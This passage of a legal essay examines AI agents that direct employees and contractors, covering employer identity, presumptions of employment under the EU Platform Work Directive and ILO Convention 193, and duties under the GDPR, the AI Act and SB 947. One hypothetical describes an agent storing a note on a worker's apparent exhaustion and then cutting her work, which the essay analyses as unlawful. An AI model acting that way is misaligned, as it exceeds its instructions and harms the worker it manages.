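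### Own staff: who may give orders and who must obey

When a company puts an AI agent in charge of its existing employees, the open question is whether it may give software the power to direct them.

In *Delegating an Employer's Managerial Prerogative to Artificial Intelligence*, Sebastian Koczur concludes that Polish law allows such delegation because it does not regulate how an employer exercises its managerial powers. A 2018 judgment of Poland's Supreme Court is something of an obstacle, because the court held that whoever exercises those powers should typically be specifically identified, and pointed to an article of the labour code on who may act for an employer. Koczur finds this unconvincing because the article mainly concerns legal transactions, while everyday management consists largely of practical steps.

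That distinction is useful outside Poland too. An AI agent could run a German shop all week, because telling a shop assistant to restock a shelf requires no formal document, but it could not give the signed notice that German law requires for a dismissal.

German employers may specify the content, place and time of work within "reasonable discretion". This requires them to weigh both sides' interests and consider any disability, according to *Weisungsrecht des Arbeitgebers* (2018), training material from the German welfare association Der Paritätische. *Algorithmic management*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes digital systems that already give such instructions in the employer's place, and treats those instructions as the employer's own.

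It is debatable whether software can weigh interests in this sense. In Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Eine fehlerhafte Entscheidung allein ist nicht automatisch rechtswidrig* (2025), the practitioner Lelley wants AI to support human decisions, not replace them, and expects judges to look more closely at whether these systems sufficiently consider employees' interests. Another practitioner, Franzmann, observes that discretion is increasingly shifting to the algorithm and that one can only hope the developers know what they are doing. But German courts mainly examine whether the result is fair, not how the employer reached it, so an AI agent's rota could pass that test even if nobody had weighed the interests involved.

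An employee must therefore normally obey a lawful and reasonable order that arrives through the agent. She owes this duty to her employer, not to the software. So the employer must make clear which messages count as its own, and she is entitled to check a strange instruction from an unfamiliar account before following it.

In 2012 a panel of Germany's Federal Labour Court held that employees had to follow unreasonable orders provisionally, until a labour court ruled on them. The court abandoned this position in 2017, so employees may now refuse at once, but they risk a judge later finding the order reasonable. An employee may face this choice a few times in a career under a human supervisor, but could face it every week under an AI agent that rearranges the rota every hour. With no human to ask, the employee may not be able to tell whether an order is a mistake.

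The employer should bear the loss when a worker follows an odd but plausible order in good faith. If a barista in Stockholm had damaged the high-speed oven by trying to cook eggs in it because Mona, the AI agent, suggested it, it would have been unfair to charge the barista for the damage.

### Marketplace errands

Theo probably has no employer for his single errand. Whoever used the agent to get the photograph normally still owes him $40 under the contract, so the lack of an employer is not a gap in the law.

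If the worker's errands became regular enough to make him an employee, whoever deployed the agent would probably be his employer. A marketplace that also deploys the agent, as RentAHuman does for its laundromat, could not defend itself by saying that it only introduced the parties.

The deployer may also be a private individual who never intended to employ anyone. A retired teacher might tell her agent to look after the garden while she is abroad. The agent hires the same man every morning for three months, tells him which beds to water and cuts his hours when he is late. Private households can be employers, so she could face a claim for holiday pay. The gardener's legal position would be the same if she had asked a neighbour to organise the watering, but the neighbour would probably have told her about the hiring. Services that offer such agents could reduce the problem by warning users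 when errands begin to look like a regular job.

### The client's agent and the contractor's staff

Now suppose that Marta has an employment contract with a small inspection firm, which supplies services to the property company. The firm pays her wages. The property company's agent still messages her directly, tells her where to start, checks her photographs and scores her. The inspection firm is her employer on paper, but the functions look like this:

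| Employer's function | What happens | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissal | The inspection firm hires her; the agent can demand her removal from the flats | Both |
| Receiving the work | Her photographs and meter readings go to the property company | Property company |
| Providing work and pay | The agent assigns visits; the inspection firm pays her | Both |
| Internal management | The agent sets the order of work, checks it and scores her | Property company |
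| Profit and risk | The firm gets a fixed fee per visit; the property company keeps the rest of the income | Mainly the property company |

Several European countries have rules against this kind of arrangement, in which one business supplies labour to another under a supposed contract for services. Article 43 of Spain's Workers' Statute allows only authorised agencies to supply workers temporarily. A contractor breaks this rule if, for example, it has no real organisation of its own or does not exercise an employer's functions. The two companies then owe wages and social security contributions jointly, and the worker may choose to become a permanent employee of either.

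In Germany, the main signs of labour supply are that the client gives the instructions and integrates the workers into its own organisation. If the supplier has no licence, the law generally treats the client as the employer. Under Italian law, a genuine contractor organises the work and bears the business risk. Marta's inspection firm would probably struggle under all three, because it does little more than run a payroll.

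American law relies more on joint employment. Courts and agencies examine how far each company controls the work. *Presuming Justice for Temp Workers* (Elmore, Griffith and Pandya, 2025) describes this inquiry as fact-intensive and often indeterminate. It quotes Samuel, a Haitian warehouse worker in New Jersey, who thought he could not take his complaints to the warehouse because he was "contracted through the agency". Marta might make the opposite mistake and forget that her own firm also has duties to her, if she hears from it once a month and from the property company's AI agent thirty times a day.

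The property company would rightly reply that every client has to tell a contractor's staff some things, such as that the lift is out of order, which safety rules apply and what kind of report the client wants. But assigning inspectors to flats and correcting their methods as they work is the contractor's job. A human client might leave these tasks to the contractor simply because messaging forty strangers is tedious. Tedium doesn't limit an agent, so a deployer that wants a genuine services contract should restrict what the agent may send and to whom.

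One solution is for the agent to write only to the inspection firm's supervisor. If the firm uses an agent too, the two systems could arrange the visits between them. Whether this made the contract genuine would depend on what the firm's agent did with the requests, which could be checked in the logs. The firm would be organising its own work if its agent planned routes, covered absences and sometimes refused a deadline, but not if it forwarded every instruction unchanged within a second.

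### A deployer nobody can find

A worker who cannot tell who deployed the agent is in the weakest position. For example, Marta might do three weeks of visits for an account with the possibly invented name "Orchid Inspections", and still be owed $900 when the account disappears.

Marta could still look for the deployer through the work itself. Somebody owned the flats, gave the agent the door codes and wanted the photographs. These facts fit the factors in UNCITRAL's guide, particularly control and benefit, though a landlord who received the reports might honestly have believed he was dealing with an established firm. The payment record is another lead, although the named customer may have acted for someone else. If the deployer paid in digital currency, an exchange may know who bought it, but she would probably need a court order to find out. Few people would go to that trouble for $900,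 let alone $40.

The marketplace does not become the employer merely because it cannot name the deployer. Any money in escrow may cover an agreed fee, but not a minimum-wage claim above that fee. The law could require marketplaces either to identify the deployer within a fixed time or to take on its obligations. Similarly, under EU product liability law, a distributor that fails to name the manufacturer or another responsible business can itself be liable for a defective product.

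Such a rule would give marketplaces a strong reason to check who is behind an account before letting its agent hire anyone. It would also make very small errands more expensive to offer and reduce privacy for hirers with legitimate reasons to want it. Hoel and Aguirre recommend, among other things, registration and control by natural persons for AI in general. For work, the registered person should be the one responsible for wages, not simply whoever opened the account.

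### Arranging for nobody to be the employer

Even when every company in a chain is known, good lawyers might divide the roles so that no company looks like an employer. One company could license the agent, another sign the contracts and a third pay the fees, while the workers chose their own hours and bid for each job. Each company would have a small role and could claim that another was the employer. Judges who consider the roles together, as in the AFMB case, can sometimes still identify an employer, but this takes time and evidence.

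A company can also actually give up control over the work. The holiday-rental platform Airbnb influences hosts through guidance, rankings and the threat of removal, but it does not direct the people who clean the flats. Its business depends on clean flats, yet a cleaner would be very unlikely to prove that Airbnb employs her. AI agents could make this model easier to copy. An agent can inspect photographs from hundreds of small cleaning firms and stop using those with poor results, without telling anyone how to clean.

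That outcome is defensible under present law because the cleaning firms make their own decisions and may well employ their cleaners. But small firms tend to pay less and attract less attention from inspectors, and they may have no money to pay a successful claim. A large company can therefore benefit from low labour standards without causing any particular breach.

Elmore and colleagues propose that US courts and enforcement agencies presume that a temporary staffing agency's client is a joint employer when its contract with the agency gives it enough control. The client could rebut the presumption with evidence. These contracts are not public, so the researchers searched lawsuit exhibits for those of the fifty largest industrial staffing agencies and found thirty-two. The clients tended to reserve the right to tell workers how to do their jobs. Most also kept significant power over hiring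 and firing, wage records and safety.

Contracts found in lawsuits may come from unusually troubled relationships, and thirty-two is a small sample for an industry with roughly 40,000 agencies. Still, the terms show which powers the clients had kept, regardless of what they later told a court.

The same idea could apply to Marta's inspection firm. A contract that lets the client's agent message, score or exclude the firm's staff would be a clear trigger for the presumption. It would also cover some clients that don't act as employers. For example, a hospital's software may tell a visiting engineer which lift to repair and when, and refuse him entry without a badge. The hospital should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the lift company trains, schedules and supervises its own engineers.

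A more serious drawback is that clients might stop checking whether a contractor's staff work safely, for fear of looking like their employer. Legislators could avoid this by specifying that safety checks do not trigger the presumption. The presumption would not cover a company that had truly given up control, since its contracts would contain nothing to trigger it. Protecting the cleaners in the Airbnb example would require duties that do not depend on control.

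When a client directs another firm's workers through an AI agent, the presumption seems fairer than the current rule because the client holds most of the evidence.

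## Presumptions of employment and the definition of a platform

The presumption that Elmore and colleagues propose would help a worker show who her employer is. European legislatures have mostly used presumptions to decide whether a worker is an employee at all. The European Union's presumption applies only to digital labour platforms, so a worker who takes orders from an AI agent can use it only if some company in the arrangement counts as such a platform.

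### How a presumption works

A worker who claims to be an employee normally has to prove it. Marta, who inspects flats on an AI agent's instructions, would have to persuade a judge that the property company directs her, checks her work and punishes refusals, and she would lose if the evidence on each side were equally strong.

With a presumption, Marta first proves a smaller set of facts, which lawyers sometimes call the trigger. She might show messages in which the agent told her which room to inspect first, and records that she had fewer visits after refusing some. The judge then treats her as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The company could try to show that she negotiated her fees, had other clients and could ignore the agent's messages without being penalised. If the evidence on both sides is equally strong this time, the company loses.

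A presumption of employment does not change the definition of an employee, so it does little for someone who plainly runs her own business. It matters most in close cases and where the company holds the records. Its value also depends on what a worker must prove to trigger it. California's ABC test requires no such proof, so the company has the burden of proof from the start. If a legislature instead required a worker to prove that she received orders, had her work checked and faced sanctions, she would win with that evidence even without the presumption.

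### The criteria the EU dropped

When the European Commission proposed the platform work directive in December 2021, the draft contained a precise trigger. Judges would presume employment if a platform did at least two of these things:

- set the worker's pay or capped it;
- imposed binding rules on appearance, conduct towards customers or how to do the work;
- supervised the work or checked its quality, including by electronic means;
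- restricted the worker's freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute;
- restricted the worker's freedom to find clients or work for others.

Marta would easily meet this test if the company were a platform, because the agent sets her fee and checks her photographs. A freelance translator might also meet it if an agency's website capped her rates and reviewed her texts, but the agency could still rebut the presumption by proving that she ran her own business.

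In June 2023 the member states' governments raised the threshold to three criteria out of seven. Twenty-two states supported that version, and Estonia, Germany, Greece, Latvia and Spain abstained, according to Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri. The European Parliament wanted a presumption without a threshold. Negotiators agreed on two criteria out of five in December 2023, but too few governments would accept the deal. A new agreement in February 2024 dropped the list and left national law to determine when the presumption applies. It passed the following month, after Estonia and Greece changed their positions, still without the support of France or Germany.

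Some governments feared that a low threshold for the list would turn real freelancers into employees. The Commission estimates that one platform worker in five is misclassified, which suggests that most are not. Unions worried that a high threshold would let platforms see exactly which terms to rewrite. That worry was realistic, since a company can give couriers a little influence over their pay, as Glovo did with its multiplier, and keep most of its control. But because the list was dropped, two couriers who use the same app in different member states may now have to prove different things.

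### What the Directive requires instead

Under article 5 of the European Union's directive, judges must presume employment if they find "facts indicating direction and control". National law determines which facts count, taking into account the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A platform that disagrees must prove that the relationship does not meet the national definition of employment.

States must ensure that the presumption makes the worker's case procedurally easier, and they may not add to what she has to prove. If France required full proof of all three powers in its subordination test before applying the presumption, the presumption would be worthless and France would probably be in breach. A courier would gain a good deal if French judges accepted location tracking and a penalty for refusals as enough to trigger it.

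One way to fill the gap is a national list of criteria. Belgium has had one since 2023, and its presumption applies when a platform meets three of the eight criteria or two of the last five. Another way is to let judges decide from existing case law when the presumption applies. With a list, workers know what evidence to collect, but the list can become outdated quickly. For example, an agent that negotiates every visit separately may never formally restrict anyone's hours, even if it stops writing to people who decline. Judges who work from case law can take that into account more easily, but their decisions are harder for everyone to predict.

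The presumption does not apply to tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a state chooses to extend it. This exception is large because unpaid contributions are often the biggest claim. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from Glovo, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Directive alone would not ease the burden of proof for an authority bringing such a claim.

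The presumption also applies only to the period from 2 December 2026, even for contracts that began earlier. A courier who sues over work from November 2026 to January 2027 could therefore have to prove her status under the old rules for November but get the presumption for January. A platform that defeats one worker's claim may face the presumption again in the next case.

Workers' representatives can also start proceedings where national law allows, and an authority that suspects misclassification must act. States must also train their inspectors and give them access to expertise in algorithmic management, which none of the four Latin American statutes requires.

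Article 3 addresses platforms that might try to avoid the presumption by having a subcontractor sign the contracts. It requires states to give people who work through an intermediary the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly. States must also make the platform and the intermediary jointly and severally liable "where appropriate", a qualification that leaves governments room to do less. Under joint and several liability, a worker can claim the whole debt from either company. If a fleet company went bankrupt owing a courier €900, the courier could recover all of it from the platform.

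In German food delivery, the dispute is often about which company should employ the couriers. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested that platforms employ them directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a ban on subcontracted labour. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the federal government was considering the ban in late September but had not published a draft.

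### Four countries by the deadline

A directive sets out what states' laws must achieve, and each state must then transpose it, or write it into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian summary of the same report. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three states, not including Lithuania.

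Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by then, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late. Spain and Portugal were not among the four, although both have had presumptions for years. The Directive requires more than a presumption, including rules on automated decisions, and it covers more kinds of work than the Spanish law.

The delay matters to workers because they generally cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. A German judge must interpret existing German law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but cannot apply article 5 directly to a delivery company. A worker who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the state in a separate lawsuit.

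Governments also risk fines. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for transposing whistle-blower protections late, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Spain had to pay €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, over a directive on work-life balance. On deadline day a Commission vice-president only urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

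National laws that implement the Directive late may also be weaker. Stawiska reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken existing protection. The Directive forbids states from using its implementation as a reason to do so, but someone would have to bring a case to enforce this.

### Two older presumptions, in Spain and Portugal

Spain's Rider Law of 2021 followed the Supreme Court's Glovo ruling and covers only the delivery of goods. It presumes employment where a company uses a platform's algorithms to exercise an employer's powers of organisation, direction and control, whether directly, indirectly or implicitly. The word "implicitly" helps a courier who never received an explicit order. But to trigger the presumption, a courier must first show most of what would prove employment anyway, so the law adds less to the Supreme Court's ruling than its name suggests. Marta could not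 use the presumption because her work does not involve delivering goods.

Companies reacted in different ways. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021. Just Eat, which employed couriers there, signed a collective agreement with the main unions. Glovo changed its app and kept using self-employed couriers for three more years. It announced in December 2024 that it would employ them, after heavy fines and with its co-founder under criminal investigation. By then, Spain had made it a crime to keep employees on sham contracts in defiance of inspectors.

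The presumption alone clearly did not change Glovo's business. Money and the threat of prosecution seem to have mattered more, though the causes are hard to separate. Inspectors could also have relied on the 2020 ruling if parliament had passed no new law.

Portugal added article 12-A to its Labour Code in 2023. It lists six signs of employment and closely resembles the Commission's draft. The signs concern pay, rules about how to work, supervision, restrictions on the worker's autonomy, disciplinary power (including deactivation) and equipment. Once a courier has shown some of them, the platform must prove that the courier is autonomous, which Glovo failed to do. If the platform argues that the courier works for an intermediary, the presumption still applies and the court decides whether the platform or the intermediary is the employer.

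This presumption is better than the Spanish one because it covers many kinds of work and does not require the courier to first prove what it is meant to presume. Yet judges applying its list can still disagree about how much autonomy is enough. In the Glovo case, the lower courts applied the same article as the Supreme Court and reached the opposite result.

The Portuguese judgments concern particular couriers, so they do not show that platforms in Portugal have started to employ their workforces. Spain's law is narrower and vaguer, but it was followed by a change affecting all of Glovo's couriers. The most likely explanation for the difference is enforcement. Spanish inspectors claimed contributions for thousands of riders at once, whereas Portuguese prosecutors had to win couriers' cases in court. For countries now writing their own triggers for a presumption of employment, the comparison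 suggests that inspection budgets deserve as much attention as the list of criteria.

### ILO Convention 193

The ILO put platform work on its agenda in 2023 and negotiated a convention on it in 2025 and 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's conference adopted it as Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

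Article 9 requires states to take appropriate measures to classify platform workers correctly. States must rely mainly on the facts about the work and the pay, "among other elements", and consider the specific features of platform work. Recommendation 198 already gave primacy to the facts, but De Stefano notes that no earlier ILO convention had.

The Convention does not require a presumption of employment. De Stefano reads the words "mainly" and "among other elements" as leaving room for one, and nothing in the article prevents it. A platform might use the same words to argue that the contract's own description of the relationship is one of the other elements. De Stefano replies that such elements must help show how the relationship works in practice. His reading fits the article's purpose better, although the drafters could have made this explicit.

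The ILO Convention takes effect twelve months after two ratifications are registered, and no country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026. If none has, it cannot take effect before December 2027. The Brazilian government has proposed ratifying it, and BWI's *Mauritius* reports that leaders of a union campaign for ratification in Mauritius met the labour minister in September.

### Two definitions of a platform

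The Directive and the Convention protect only people who work through a digital labour platform. Article 2 of the Directive and article 1 of the Convention define such a platform similarly, with some differences that matter for AI agents.

| | Directive | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a platform | A natural or legal person | A legal person, or a natural person where national law provides for it |
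| Role in the work | Provides a service in which organising people's paid work is a necessary and essential part | Organises or facilitates people's paid work for the provision of a service |
| Who asks for it | The recipient of the service | The recipient or "requestor" |
| Technology | A service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, with automated monitoring or decision-making | Digital technologies, with automated decision-making |
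| Exclusions | Services mainly for exploiting or sharing assets, or for resale by non-professionals | Limited categories that a state may exclude if they raise special, substantial problems |

An AI agent cannot be a platform under either definition because it is not a person, but the company or individual behind it might be. Portugal's article 12-A is narrower because it covers only organisations that operate under their own brand and business model.

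Neither definition covers a simple noticeboard. The Directive's preamble excludes websites that only display offers or list people in an area. De Stefano finds support for a similar limit in the record of the ILO negotiations.

### A marketplace for AI agents

RentAHuman does more than a noticeboard because it helps agents find workers, holds the money and settles disputes. To count as a platform under the Directive, a company must at least play a significant role in matching requests with people available for a task. RentAHuman is American, but that makes no difference if the errand takes place in the EU.

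Automation is the condition that RentAHuman is least certain to meet. When Theo photographs the broken window, the software that reviews his picture belongs to the hirer. The Directive extends a platform's duties to systems that an outside provider manages on the platform's behalf, but a hirer's agent acts for the hirer. RentAHuman could therefore argue that it only passes on other people's decisions. But the site collects reviews of workers and pays them automatically if the hirer does nothing. The Directive covers any electronic system that supports the evaluation of work, so the site probably qualifies. Reviews alone would be weaker evidence under the Convention, because its definition requires automated decision-making. The automatic payments and the broad word "facilitates" strengthen the case that the site meets that definition.

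The presumption would still do little for most of the site's workers, because it concerns their relationship with the platform. Suppose a hirer's AI agent gives a woman errands every morning, corrects her while she works and offers her fewer errands after each refusal. The hirer controls her work, but the platform is the marketplace. The hirer is not an intermediary either, since an intermediary supplies workers to or through a platform. She would therefore have to prove under the ordinary rules that the hirer employs her.

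The Directive was written with companies such as Uber in mind, which both find the work and control it. A marketplace for AI agents separates these roles, but RentAHuman may do both at its own laundromat. The Directive's preamble allows for platforms that provide a service to themselves or to another company in their group, so a person who runs errands for the laundromat would have a much better claim to the presumption.

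### A company's own agent

Whether Marta's property company is a platform depends on what it sells. If landlords order inspections on its website and its AI agent finds, instructs and scores the inspectors, the company meets all four of the Directive's conditions. The landlord requests a service partly by electronic means, and the service consists largely of Marta's work. The company would then resemble the one in the German photo-errand case, which sold checks of shop displays to brands, and Marta could invoke the presumption of employment against the company that actually directs her.

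If the company inspects flats that it lets to tenants, it is probably not a platform. The service it provides is accommodation, which the Directive excludes as the exploitation of assets, and the inspections are only incidental to it. The preamble's remark about platforms that serve themselves, which Marta could cite, seems to concern only businesses that are already platforms. It would be surprising if the remark made every company that recruits through an agent a platform.

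So the burden of proof may depend on whether the company manages the flats for landlords or lets them itself, although the agent sends Marta the same messages in both cases. This is hard to justify, because the reasons for the presumption are the power imbalance and the company's control of the evidence, and these apply equally in both cases.

The Convention's word "requestor" probably does not close the gap. Nothing in article 1 requires the requestor and the platform to be different people, so Marta could argue that a company which uses an agent to get its own flats inspected is both. But then a hospital that uses software to schedule its own nurses would also be a platform, and the negotiators can hardly have intended that. The argument is even weaker for the retired teacher whose agent hires a gardener, because she organises nothing for anyone else.

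National legislators could avoid the problem by applying the presumption to any company that uses automated systems to direct people, whatever it sells. That would help Marta in both versions of her case. It would also cover many small firms that use ordinary scheduling software, so the law would need to require more than a digital rota to trigger the presumption.

### A shop run by an agent

Andon Market is outside the Directive because its staff work in California. The Stockholm café is a better test, but its customers buy coffee at the counter, which is not a service at a distance. Even if they ordered online, Mona would not be matching each order with an individual available for that task, because the baristas make whatever comes in during their shift. If needing staff were enough, any business with employees and a website would be a platform. The Convention would probably exclude the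 café for the same reason, despite its looser wording.

Being outside the presumption matters little to the baristas, because nobody disputes that they are employees. However, they are also not covered by the Directive's rules on automated decisions, including the requirement that a human make any decision to end someone's work.

The result could change if the café began to deliver. Suppose customers ordered sandwiches through an app, and Mona offered each delivery to self-employed couriers, chose among them and tracked the journey. Delivery would be an essential part of that service, and the company behind the café could well be a platform in relation to the couriers. A courier could use the presumption against the company, but the barista would remain outside the Directive even though Mona gave orders to both.

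## Duties that apply to automated management whatever the worker's status

Several recent laws impose duties on deployers of automated systems that affect people's work, and often protect contractors as well as employees. A deployer that employs nobody may therefore still have to explain its agent's decisions and have a human make the most serious ones. For example, if Mona stopped offering deliveries to a self-employed courier for the Stockholm café, he could have a right to know why, even if he could not prove that he was an employee.

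### The Directive's rules on automated systems

Chapter III of the European Union's Platform Work Directive applies to systems that monitor or evaluate platform work and systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. Because the chapter covers systems that support decisions, a platform cannot avoid the rules by having its software only make recommendations. Most of the chapter protects self-employed people as well as employees.

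Article 7 bars a platform from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while she is neither working nor offering to work. It also bars the platform from using data to predict whether she will join a union, or to infer traits such as her health, religion or ethnic origin.

Platforms with ordinary apps can comply largely by not collecting such data. This is harder with an agent that talks to people. Suppose Marta tells the agent that she slept badly and will be late. The agent needs that message to move her visit. But if it also saves a note that she seems exhausted and then offers her fewer visits, the platform has probably broken the ban, even though nobody told the agent to keep such notes. The platform would have to restrict what the agent stores and check its memory from time to time.

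Under article 9, the platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, which systems it uses, what those systems monitor and what kinds of decisions they make. It must also disclose the systems' main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. A company that uses a ranking formula can list its parameters, but an agent given only a general goal may have no fixed ones. The company might then have to set some, such as a rule on how many refusals count against an inspector, which would reduce the agent's discretion.

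Article 10 requires human oversight. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers. That is a long interval for AI agents, since the model behind the agent at Andon Market changed within months of the shop's opening. The platform must also have enough staff with the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Cutting Marta from 25 visits a week to two could well qualify.

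Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and for a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

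Only employees benefit from articles 12 to 14. Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents and mental strain from their systems, and forbids them to use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. Articles 13 and 14 concern information and consultation when a platform introduces or substantially changes a system. An employed courier could therefore invoke the Directive against a bonus that rewards dangerous speed, but a self-employed courier could not. Since most member states missed the December deadline, many couriers, whether employed or self-employed, cannot yet use the Directive's rules against a platform.

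### Human involvement under Convention 193

Articles 13 to 15 of the ILO's Convention 193, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, contain a looser version of the same rights. States must require platforms to tell workers about systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and must ensure that platforms use those systems consistently with fundamental rights at work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant adverse decisions. For non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, they can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement".

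Under the Directive, a person must decide before the account is closed, whereas the Convention allows software to close it first and requires a human only if the worker asks for a review, by which time she may have lost a week's income. The word "appropriate" also gives states wide discretion. One government could require a manager who can reinstate the worker, while another might accept an employee who reads the complaint and forwards it to the software.

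### Uber, Ola and article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is for decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

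In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this right to drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Many of them worked in Britain but could sue in Amsterdam because the companies that controlled their data were there. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the team's members had or that they had spoken to the drivers. It found the human involvement little more than symbolic and therefore treated the decisions as automated.

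The appeal court also treated some decisions about allocating rides and setting fares as automated decisions with significant effects, and ordered the companies to explain how those decisions were made. For Ola, these included the use of a driver's earnings profile and a fraud probability score. The court held that the companies could not refuse all explanation in order to protect trade secrets.

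None of this depended on whether the drivers were employees. Article 22 does allow some automated management. A ride-hailing company can plausibly argue that automation is necessary for the contract because no human could assign thousands of rides a minute. That argument is much weaker for closing an account, since a suspected fraud case can usually wait for a person to read the file.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made article 22 harder to avoid. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when refusing a loan. By analogy, an agent's recommendation to drop Marta could itself be the decision, even if a manager signs the message. The analogy is imperfect because the credit agency and the lender were separate companies, while Marta's manager and the agent are part of the same one.

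Data protection law also leaves much of a manager's power unrestricted. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with that law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes many management systems as high-risk because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. The category covers AI that recruits people, monitors or evaluates their performance, influences promotion or termination, or allocates tasks according to behaviour or personal traits. Under the task-allocation criterion, an agent that favours inspectors who seldom refuse jobs is high-risk, but one that sends the nearest inspector to each flat may not be. The Act expressly mentions access to self-employment, so contractors are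 included.

A deployer of such a system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, and they can request an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Only employers must inform staff and their representatives before introducing a system at work. The retired teacher whose agent hires a gardener would probably have none of these duties, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

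A company that builds its own automated manager from a general-purpose model may take on the heavier duties of a developer, such as risk management and technical documentation. The Act can treat the company as the system's provider if it puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. Many companies that tell a chatbot to run a team may not realise this.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the model that runs an agent might be such a change, but that will probably depend on what else changes with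 it.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data such as faces and voices. On that reading, the ban would not stop an agent from judging Marta's mood from her text messages, but the Platform Work Directive would.

### The proposal for all workplaces

A property company that lets its own flats is probably not a platform, so the Directive would not bind it. In its December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. The Parliament cannot introduce such a law itself.

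The Commission has chosen to include the subject in a broader Quality Jobs Act. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November 2026 that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to adopt the proposal, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. It was still unpublished on 1 December, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. Even after publication, the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text, so no employer will have to comply soon.

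The two authors want the Act to require risk assessments, independent human review and the suspension of harmful systems, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They cite a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management. Most of those companies are not platforms. The authors describe the Act as a chance to apply the Directive's lessons to conventional employment, but it is uncertain how much of the Act would help contractors.

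### California's SB 947

California acted faster, but its law covers fewer people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025 as too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed its successor, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The state's union federation sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

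The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data about her that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

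The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show what the sponsors gave up. Earlier versions protected "workers" and covered deactivation. The final one gives these rights to employees and has lost a provision that let workers sue for damages themselves. A contractor must therefore win the argument about status before using the law, although California's ABC test makes that easier than in most places. (A stray reference to a "deactivation decision" survives in the section on proof, which somebody will no doubt cite in court.)

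| Law | Protects contractors? | What a human must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, on platforms, except for the rules on safety and consultation | Take any decision to suspend or close an account, and handle reviews | 2 December 2026, through national law |
| Convention 193 | Yes, on platforms | Take an "appropriate" part in a review, if the worker requests one | Not in force |
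| GDPR, article 22 | Yes | Intervene on request where the law permits a fully automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act | Yes, apart from the duties specific to employers | Oversee the system, with authority to override it | 2 December 2027 |
| SB 947 | No | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests primarily on software | 1 July 2027 |

### An agent proposes to drop Marta

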